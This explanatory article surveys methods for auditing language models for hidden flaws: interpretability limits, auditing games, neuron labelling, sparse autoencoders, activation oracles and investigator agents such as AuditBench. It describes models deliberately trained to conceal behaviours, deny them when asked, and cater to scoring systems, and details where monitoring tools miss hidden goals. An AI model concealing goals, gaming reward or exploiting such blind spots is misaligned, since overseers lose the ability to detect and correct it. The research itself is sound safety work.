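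Best-case results have become much stronger. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in 2026 as its most capable model to date, sometimes broke rules during testing. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's safety documentation, interpretability tools regularly found representations of rule-breaking and concealment during these acts, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of either. However, the researchers had particular acts to examine, which is much easier than showing that a model contains no plan to misbehave in the future.

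In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that networks seem opaque mainly because people have used poor tools and too little imagination. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers had often cited as an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann or a snail's shell. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

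Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointy objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. If meaning can lie in combinations of neurons, an inspector could label every neuron correctly and still miss something. Leading models also have millions of neurons to label, compared with 307,200 in GPT-2 XL.

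Nanda's *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) points out that an inspector who finds no deceptive circuit still has to ask whether there is none or the search missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. One reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another reader replied that existing explanations accounted for only about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that people had tried to explain. Nanda added that a reconstruction built from features could still include behaviour that people don't understand, for instance through the exact values of the activations.

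Nanda still wants to use interpretability alongside other methods, because its mistakes should differ from those of behavioural tests. A strategy from Anthropic, which compares safeguards to bowling-lane bumpers, similarly combines interpretability audits with behavioural tests and monitoring after release, so that developers can catch a bad model and correct course even if one defence fails. Amodei says Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect *most* problems in a model by 2027. That would be very useful for finding ordinary faults, but it would fall short of worst-case transparency.

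### Too many flaws to choose from

A reader of Hubinger's 2021 proposal raised the practical objection that every language model has countless small defects, so an auditor could correctly report one without finding the one the attacker planted. For example, if the specification is to complete text as an average person would, the auditor could report that the model doesn't know a paperclip is bigger than a staple.

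Hubinger replied that each player can help. If auditors keep reporting unrelated defects, the planted one was subtler than it needed to be, and the attacker can plant a larger one. The judge can write a stricter specification, for example by naming an ordinary model for comparison. The auditor may sample text from that model but not inspect its internals, because comparing the weights could expose the change. Auditors can also get better at telling planted flaws from natural ones. If the attacker always works by further training, there is a correct answer about what data the attacker used, and auditors can practise until they find it.

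This solves the problem in the game, but a real audit has no attacker to enlarge the flaw and no judge who knows the answer. The acceptable behaviour standard helps somewhat, because a model that is wrong about paperclips still meets it and the auditor can move on. It helps less when the auditor finds a circuit whose purpose is unclear and must decide whether it is harmless or part of something worse.

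Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that auditing games have become a prominent way to measure interpretability tools, but that researchers usually create the flaw through brief, narrow training. Results can vary with the details of that training, and it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviour helps equally with behaviour that arose on its own.

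### Too few auditors and too little time

In an exercise among Anthropic's own researchers, a red team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to find it. Amodei reports that multiple blue teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. People can therefore find a model's faults at least sometimes, though in this case other people had designed the fault.

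It has been hard to learn much more than that from human players. In July 2025, after auditing its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described several limits of human auditing. An audit takes a lot of researchers' time, and developers keep producing more models with more behaviour to examine. Auditors differ in skill, and nobody can play the same game twice because they know the answer after the first attempt. Anthropic judged it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results.

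A comparison between a few teams is weak evidence that a tool helps. Suppose ten teams audit a model, five with a new tool and five without, and four of the teams with the tool find the planted flaw, against two of the others. If the same six teams would have succeeded anyway, dividing the ten at random would produce a gap at least this favourable to the tool about 26% of the time. Researchers can't settle the matter by asking the same teams to try again, so they have to find new teams or plant a new flaw, which may be easier or harder to find than the old one. To address this problem, Anthropic built AI agents that can repeat an audit from the same starting point.

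Human auditors also have to work to the developer's timetable. *Section 4a* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour testing window, whose participants included interpretability staff, before making Claude Mythos Preview available in its internal agentic tools. A day is enough to run prepared tests and follow up a few surprises, but not to examine a network neuron by neuron.

Outside inspectors can have even less time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI after a security incident in July 2026. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit were given two days on site, later extended to six. They were reconstructing what AI agents had done rather than auditing a model's internals, but they were also short of time. There was so much material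 that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

In November OpenAI announced further assessments by four outside groups, including METR and Goodfire. Goodfire will use its interpretability platform to monitor training runs and investigate unwanted behaviour. It says it will have "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models and systems, but Mother Jones points out that neither the phrase nor the assessment has been explained in much detail. For some of the other groups, OpenAI will choose which staff they can speak to or approve the models they can examine. Even with very good tools, an inspector working under such terms may miss a flaw because of what the developer withholds.

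Even company audits now use AI alongside people. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's methods on planted saboteurs, using a human auditor who worked with an AI agent.

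## Language models that describe another model's internals

People can't examine millions of neurons one at a time, but language models can do much of this work for them. In one method, a language model writes a short label for each neuron or feature, which people can then look up. In another, researchers train a language model to take activations as input and answer plain-language questions about them. Both methods produce descriptions in English, which the inspector then has to check for accuracy.

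### Labelling neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the labelling method at OpenAI. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, the same small model whose neurons Cammarata has since re-examined, and used the much larger GPT-4 to do the reading. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps:

1. GPT-2 XL reads 50,000 pieces of text while the researchers record one neuron's activation at every token (a word or part of a word).
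2. GPT-4 receives the 20 pieces on which the neuron was most active, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short label.
3. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the label and some test text but not the activations. It predicts how active the neuron will be at each token.
4. The researchers compare the predictions with the true activations.

The comparison is usually a correlation. If aᵢ is the true activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

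Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²].

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means they are unrelated to it.

Suppose a neuron responds to Canadian cities. On the five words "Toronto beat Ottawa by two", its activations are 8, 0, 10, 0 and 2. GPT-4 has labelled the neuron "names of cities", so the simulator predicts 10, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both sets average 4. The numerator is 100 and the two sums in the denominator are 88 and 120, so the score is 100/√(88 × 120), or about 0.97.

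The label is still too broad. On "Paris beat Ottawa by two", the neuron's activations would be 0, 0, 10, 0 and 2, but the simulator would predict the same numbers as before, and the score would drop to 0.55. GPT-4 wrote the label from the 20 passages that activated the neuron most. All of them mentioned Canadian cities, so GPT-4 couldn't tell whether the neuron responded to cities in general or only to Canadian ones. Bills and colleagues also scored labels on a mixture of top passages and random ones, but random text seldom mentions a city outside Canada, so a label like this could keep most of its score. Leo Gao, one of the team, was the first to notice that GPT-4's explanations were too broad.

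A stricter test feeds the simulated activations back into the subject model and measures how much its output changes. Call that change D(simulated), and let D(mean) be the change when the neuron is simply held at its average value. The score is

1 − D(simulated)/D(mean),

so a label earns nothing unless it does better than the average. This test takes a lot of computation, and the team mostly relied on the correlation.

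OpenAI's short announcement *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that GPT-4 labelled every neuron and that just over 1,000 of the labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Most of these well-explained neurons weren't very interesting, and GPT-4 explained many of the interesting ones poorly. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Labels improved slowly as the explaining model grew, but Atkinson and Feucht note that scores fell sharply as the model being explained grew, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to inspect the largest models.

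*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same labels more strictly. It checked whether a neuron activates on all the text that refers to the labelled concept and on no other text, and whether the neuron carries that concept through the model's calculation. Even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect. GPT-4 is several generations old, and Cammarata's recent work suggests that newer models write much better labels. But a better model working from the same 20 passages would still have no reason to rule out Paris.

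### Sparse autoencoders

Part of the trouble was that GPT-4 had to label neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, which no short label fits. Bills and colleagues looked for directions in the activations that were easier to explain. They started from random directions, had GPT-4 label each one, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions, and repeated. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons.

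A sparse autoencoder finds such directions in bulk and without any labels. Let x be the list of activations at one token. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each d is a fixed direction, each f says how active that feature is at this token, and b is a constant. The number of features, n, is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. One half of the network, the encoder, works out the f values from x. The other half, the decoder, adds the directions back together to give a copy, x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

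‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|).

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The network therefore learns features that are rarely active but each account for a lot of the activations when they are.

The autoencoder is not given a list of concepts to look for, so it can find some that no inspector would have thought of. It can also miss or distort concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several common failures. Some features never activate, and others are duplicates. One concept may split across several features, or a specific feature may absorb some of the cases that belong to a general one. For example, a deception feature might not activate on tax fraud because a separate fraud feature covers those cases, so an inspector who watched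 only the deception feature would miss them. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also produce different features.

Each feature still needs a description of what it stands for. When there are millions of features, a language model usually writes these descriptions, using a method derived from the 2023 one.

### Testing a label by experiment

As the Canadian neuron shows, a labelling model needs to be able to try inputs such as "Paris" and see how the neuron responds. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early system of this kind for image models, MAIA, which generates and edits pictures to see which ones activate a neuron. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents one for language models. Its agent keeps several competing labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should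 activate the feature and 12 closely matched prompts that should not, and runs them all through the subject model. It then scores the label on seven measures and revises it based on where it did worst.

In one case, the ordinary method had labelled a feature as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. The agent's experiments showed that informal French mattered most, and all four of its revised labels reflected this. For another feature, labels about computer code and equations did about as well as labels about medical research, so the agent reported that the feature had more than one meaning.

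Marin-Llobet and Ferrando checked how often a revised label outranked the original. It did for about 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's language model, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the agent could make up to four revisions, each with its own chance of beating the original. If all five labels were equally good and the ranking were random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The ranking also used the same seven measures that had guided the revisions. The French feature is more convincing evidence because the experiments exposed a particular mistake.

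The agent can also search for features. An inspector usually starts with a worry, such as whether a model has a feature for harmful requests, and doesn't know which of many thousands of features to look at. The agent compares activations on prompts about that worry and on other prompts, picks out features whose activations differ reliably, and has a language model screen the results. Only 0.2% to 4% of the initial candidates pass. This works for languages, programming and harmful content because anyone can write prompts on those subjects. It would not find the circuit triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 unless the inspector already suspected something of the kind.

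Even a well-tested label mainly describes what activates a feature. The agent can alter a feature and watch the output, but by default this test doesn't count towards the ranking. A labelling model could also still write a misleading label on purpose.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle skips the dictionary. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations, building on earlier systems that handled only narrow kinds of question. An inspector uses the oracle as follows:

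1. Run the subject model on some text and save its activations at chosen tokens, typically from a layer about halfway through the network.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle containing the layer's number, one placeholder for each saved activation, and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The placeholders are ordinary question marks.
3. When the oracle has processed its prompt as far as its second layer, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
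4. Let the oracle carry on and write its answer.

If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the saved one, the addition is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

This rescales v to the same length as h, so the oracle receives inputs of a familiar size. It receives the direction of the saved activation but not its original strength. An earlier design replaced h altogether, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried this at the second layer, activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

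The oracle is normally a copy of the subject model, which means that it already represents information in much the same way. Training adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, using about a million examples of three kinds:

- *Hidden instructions (64,000 examples).* The subject model has an instruction to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and answers questions about the model's behaviour.
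- *Yes-or-no questions (336,000).* The oracle says whether a statement is true, whether a review is favourable, which tense a verb is in, and so on.
- *Missing words (600,000).* The oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts the words just before or after it. Nobody has to write the answers, so researchers can produce as many of these examples as they like.

All this takes about ten hours on one high-end processor for a model with eight billion weights. None of the training examples comes from a model with a planted secret, but Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on four auditing tasks that use such models.

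In the Taboo task, each of 20 subject models had learnt to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool, meaning one that uses the model's internals. In another task, the subject followed a coded instruction that it had learnt not to reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box tool. A black-box method beat the oracle only on this task, because clever prompting could get the model to reveal the instruction. The oracle also beat earlier white-box tools at identifying which gender a model had learnt to assume its user was.

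The last task is closest to a safety audit. The subjects had learnt to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between each subject's activations and those of the original model, and an AI agent used its answers to work out what had changed. This method averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as the best earlier white-box tool. A score of 2 means, for example, recognising that the training was about finance but not that the advice was harmful, which would give an inspector little reason to worry. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that a higher score was possible, since most of these subjects behaved well on other topics.

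### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

More than half of an oracle's training consists of recovering nearby words, which makes its answers hard to interpret. Suppose a model mentions modular arithmetic in its written reasoning and then changes its answer. If the oracle reports that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may have detected uncertainty in the activations, or it may have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" and guessed the rest, as any reader of the text could. Researchers call the second possibility text inversion.

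In March 2026, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reported a test designed to separate the two. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, with one problem in each pair missing a fact needed to solve it. From the subject model's working they took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in either version, so the wording didn't show whether a fact was missing. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was. The subject model itself may not have represented the gap at every phrase, so the oracle might not have had much to read, but it clearly didn't read enough to be useful here. In a separate set of 77 answers about reasoning problems, 49.4% were too vague or generic to be much use.

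The oracles did better in other tests. When the researchers nudged a model's activations towards the concept of a pirate, the oracle detected this before the text changed. Karvonen and colleagues had also tried to rule out text inversion by teaching models facts about 100 invented people. They then gave the oracle activations produced by a person's name alone. Oracles for the open models correctly answered about 14% of questions such as "What is this person's favourite food?", and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. These facts weren't in the text, so the oracles must have recovered them from the activations.

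Some of the poor results also came from how researchers asked their questions. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that some oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was just agreeing with its user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet 83% of the time, it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a case where the model was just agreeing than for one where it wasn't. The researchers also built a better oracle, mainly by training it on questions about what a model would write next, chosen so that the text so far didn't give the answer away. This raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 means chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. The improved oracle still often makes things up, and in many settings an inspector could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

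### An inspector built from its subject

The oracle starts as a copy of the subject, so it has roughly the same general ability. This partly meets the demand for an inspector as capable as the model, and developers can build a new oracle cheaply for each new model. Karvonen and colleagues also cite evidence that language models explain their own computations better than other models can.

However, a capable oracle can also draw its own conclusions and report them as the subject's. Anthropic's post *Activation Oracles* gives the hypothetical example of a subject that has noticed several facts about its user but hasn't concluded that the user is Irish. The oracle might combine those facts and report that the subject thinks the user is Irish. A simpler tool is less likely to make this mistake, because it can't draw the conclusion itself.

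*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports the same problem with Chinese models that have learnt about politically sensitive events but refuse to discuss them. When asked whether the subject model was hiding information about Tiananmen Square, the oracle answered yes. But the oracle was built from the same model and had learnt the same history, and on some of these prompts it revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations. Its own training had apparently weakened its censorship, so it was answering from what it had learnt.

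An oracle built from the model it inspects may inherit that model's flaws as well as its knowledge. In the Taboo tests, the researchers built each oracle from the original model and planted the secret afterwards, in a separate copy. A real inspector may have no clean original, since some unwanted behaviour appears early in training and nobody may know when it began. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports on two oracles that researchers built from models with a planted quirk, one about Italian food and the other about military submarines. The oracles rarely identified the quirk they had started with.

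Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, looked at a related way of acquiring a blind spot. They made 20 Taboo models from Qwen3-8B, four for each of the hidden words leaf, moon, wave, flag and book. Two of the four gave hints, and the other two refused to discuss the word. They trained an oracle on the activations of each model, along with a base oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf". It was especially bad at it. For models trained only on the game and willing to give hints, the average rates of finding the exact word were:

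- 94% for the base oracle
- 71% for oracles trained on models with a different hidden word
- 35% for oracles trained on models with the same hidden word.

Every oracle did worse on the models that refused, and the differences between oracles were smaller there. Training on the matching word still gave no reliable advantage.

Bersia and Gaintseva trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the oracle's own activations. The probe could still tell which word was hidden, so the oracle had lost the word between those activations and its answer. When they removed the effect of the training from six middle layers, the word became more likely again. When a subject hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on either word favoured the other. This is possibly because the hidden word left a trace in every training example, whatever the right answer was, so the oracle learnt to ignore it. The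 study covers one small model and five harmless words, and nobody has shown the same effect for a hidden goal, but a goal that influences everything a model does would also be present in every example.

### How sure is the oracle?

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether an inspector can tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. They compared five methods of estimating confidence in an answer, using the Taboo task with 20 secret words and four oracles built from Qwen and Gemma models. They collected 6,000 samples for each oracle and method.

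The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It is 0 when the two match at every confidence level, so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Separation is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

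| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability of the label "very high", out of five labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| The probability the oracle gives to its answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 answers to the same question | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
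| The oracle scores a list of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence is not useful for judging whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong.

The oracle does best by a wide margin when given a list of 20 candidate words. When it writes freely, nearly all its wrong answers are generic words such as "secret" or "password", which crowd out the right one. On those same samples, scoring the listed words finds the right one a third to a half of the time, so the oracle detects information that its written answers leave out. But an inspector looking for an unknown goal has no such list, and Torrielli and colleagues consider this case both the most important for auditing and the hardest.

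Without a list, the inspector can ask the same question many times and keep only the answers that agree. Bauer and colleagues tried this on a secret-word task where single answers were right 46.6% of the time. They took ten answers to each question and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. The kept answers were right 94.3% of the time but covered only 19.4% of the questions.

### How a person could check an answer

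Checking whether an oracle's repeated answers agree filters out occasional errors, but not errors the oracle makes every time. Bersia and Gaintseva found that their oracles often remained confident when they named the wrong word. Anyone relying on an oracle therefore has to compare its answers with other evidence.

An easy way to check an oracle's answers is to ask it the same question without the activations, and to ask an ordinary model given only the text. If the answers match the oracle's original ones, the activations have added nothing. The wording of the question can also cause errors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to find out whether a model believed it was being tested or was in real use. Language models can favour whichever option comes last, so the researchers asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged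 the results.

A stronger check is to see whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made this part of the training. One copy of the subject model describes an activation in a few paragraphs. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, and the first earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes. This is the simulator's test from 2023 applied to a whole activation. The score is

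1 − (average squared error)/(average squared distance from the mean activation),

and the finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can contain false claims even when it produces a good reconstruction. For instance, descriptions of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. False claims about the text were common, and training did not make them rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They read the descriptions for themes and then look for other evidence.

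In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and when they searched for it, they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude changed its rhyme to match about half the time. When the behaviour changes as the edit predicts, the description has captured something the model was using. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the reconstruction may be poor or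 the model may store the same plan elsewhere.

These checks all start from the oracle's output. To find out what that output omits, a person can plant a known secret in a copy of the subject and see whether the oracle reports it, or put the same question to several oracles with different training. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the oracles trained on other words found the hidden word about twice as often as the oracle that should have been best at finding it. But the researchers knew which word to look for, and an inspector can test an oracle for blind spots only on concepts that somebody has thought to plant.

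## AI agents that run whole audits

An activation oracle only answers questions, so somebody still has to decide what to ask, follow up on the answers and draw conclusions from them. An investigator agent is an AI agent, usually a chat model with a set of tools, that does all this itself. It chooses which tools to use, forms hypotheses about the subject model and reports what it finds.

### One audit from start to finish

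Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe an audit of a model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. They had trained the model to do this and not to admit it. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They told it that the audited model had a hidden behaviour, but not what it was.

The agent can start by chatting with the subject. It can write the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) and send messages over several turns. It records its observations in a research log and keeps a separate list of candidate behaviours. Chat alone rarely exposes this habit, because the subject answers ordinary users normally.

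The agent also has a tool called user sampling, which makes the subject write a user's message instead of the assistant's reply it would normally write. A helper model supplies up to 100 openings, so the agent sees a wide sample. In some of the messages, the user claimed to do research at Anthropic, because the subject had learnt its habit from conversations with such users.

This led the agent to hypothesize that the subject treats people differently depending on where they work. The agent tested this by writing as users from different AI companies, and the subject effusively praised only those from Anthropic.

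Once the agent has written 25,000 tokens, it must summarise its findings as ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model checks the guesses, and the agent succeeds if any of them is right. With user sampling, it succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on this model.

An interpretability tool can supply the hypothesis in the same way. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an investigator agent used such tools on another model and came to suspect that it recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, where tap water is excellent, and the model told it to pack bottled water. In both audits, the agent needed an ordinary conversation to confirm the hypothesis.

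### Anthropic's three agents

The bottled-water investigator was one of three auditing agents that Anthropic described in July 2025. Its main test was an auditing game that human teams had already played. The model being audited had learnt from invented documents that the systems used to score AI answers have dozens of odd preferences. Boyer (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a set of reading-group notes on Anthropic's full report, gives the examples of a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The model catered to these preferences, and to win, an auditor had to discover that its underlying goal was to please the scoring systems.

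Three of the four human teams had won, while a single investigator agent won 13% of the time. When Anthropic had another agent pool the findings of several investigators, the success rate rose to 42%. The pooling agent combined ten investigations, according to both TAO Daily's *Anthropic deploys AI agents to audit models for safety* and Boyer.

Ten runs should have done better than this. Suppose the runs are independent and a perfect judge picks out a correct report whenever there is one. The chance of success with k runs is then

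1 − 0.87ᵏ,

which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. Anthropic's ten runs therefore achieved about what four would have achieved with a perfect judge.

Either the runs tended to fail together, or the pooling agent missed correct reports. The second seems likelier in this game, because every run examined the same model from the same starting point and differed by little except chance. If the runs were independent, at least one report would be correct 75% of the time, and the pooling agent used a correct report in just over half of those cases. Picking out a correct report is hard, because on average only 1.3 of the ten would be correct. The chance that at least two are correct is 38%, so a judge who accepted an answer only when a second report supported it would do about as well as the pooling agent did.

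Anthropic found that single investigator agents often fixated on an early hypothesis and sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't. Boyer adds that the agents didn't page through all of a tool's results and that each run took three to eight hours. An agent seemed to have a good chance of winning the game only if it had either interpretability tools or a way to search the training data by meaning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

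The second agent builds tests for behaviours that a person has already described to it in writing. It writes prompts, code and a scoring method to measure how often a model behaves that way. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. Boyer names self-promotion, cheating on programming tests and deliberately poor research. Access to the subject helped this agent only a little, and giving it an example prompt that could bring out the behaviour made its tests worse.

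The third agent, which Anthropic developed for the safety assessment of Claude 4, looks for any kind of worrying behaviour. It works from a list of 255 short suggestions for scenarios, tries each twice, and keeps the 60 most worrying of the 510 conversations. It exposed seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the conversations and decide which ones mattered.

This last result may somewhat overstate the agent's ability. Boyer reports that the researchers put the ten behaviours in the subject's system prompt, and that the agent sometimes used these instructions to expose them. There would be no such instructions to find if the model had learnt the behaviours in training.

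### Fifty-six models with something to hide

The hidden-goal game used only one subject, so it can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench, released in March 2026, has 56 subjects. Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and trained it to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some appear in almost every conversation, such as flattery or trying to make the user emotionally attached. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as criticism of proposed AI regulation or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

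They planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learnt it from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learnt it from 40,000 invented documents describing how PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour in tests.

Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, using two methods. The milder method trained a model to copy answers with the confession removed. The stronger one also penalised the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method reduced the confession rate from about 51% of test prompts to about 2% for models taught from documents, and from about 9% to about 1% for those taught from conversations. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

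The investigator audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. With chat alone, it succeeded in about 37% of audits in the results released in March and 35.5% in the revised paper. The table gives revised figures for chat alone and for eight of the other 12 sets, each of which adds one tool to chat. Prefilling means writing the first words of the subject's reply for it. Text completion gives the subject raw text to continue, with no user or assistant.

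| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the subject more honest | 22.3% |

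The same three tools were useless when the agent wrote the prompts, but were the best available when a helper wrote the prompts in batches of 20 or 100. All three work without access to the subject's internals.

Text completion with a helper succeeded 58% of the time on average, but it worked much better on models taught from documents than on those taught from conversations. On the models taught from documents, it succeeded 87% of the time after the milder training and 83% after the stronger. Since each of the four groups has 14 models, the overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models taught from conversations. The likely reason for the difference is that a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when it continues raw text. An auditor can't count on finding such documents when a flaw has arisen naturally.

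Interpretability tools helped mainly on the easiest group, the models taught from documents and given the milder training, where the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that were taught from conversations and given the milder training. On models given the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for those taught from documents and 3.8 points for those taught from conversations. Activation oracles and one method of altering activations did best. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

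The tools could still matter a great deal in a particular case. One model in the easiest group expressed scepticism about AI regulation, and the agent found this in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. If these are the true rates, ten independent runs using chat alone, with a perfect judge, would find the behaviour only 48% of the time, while a single run with the activation oracle would find it about 88% of the time.

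Success averaged 22.2% on the hardest group, the models taught from conversations and given the stronger training. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best one gained 2.1 points.

### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran it on a fixed set of prompts and checked whether its output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

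This is partly because the agent doesn't use its tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. On the behaviours that the version with a helper reliably exposed, the version without one succeeded in only about 15% of runs. The agent also used tools badly. When it could choose the first words of the subject's reply, it often chose words the subject would probably have written anyway, so the tool added nothing to an ordinary chat.

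A tool can also draw the agent away from a search that would have worked. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, holds conversations with a subject and summarises the most suspicious ones. With these summaries, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Agents with the summaries questioned the subject roughly a third as often, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

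Trying to make subjects more honest caused similar trouble. The altered subjects often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false confessions, which lowered its success rate by 11 points in the easiest group.

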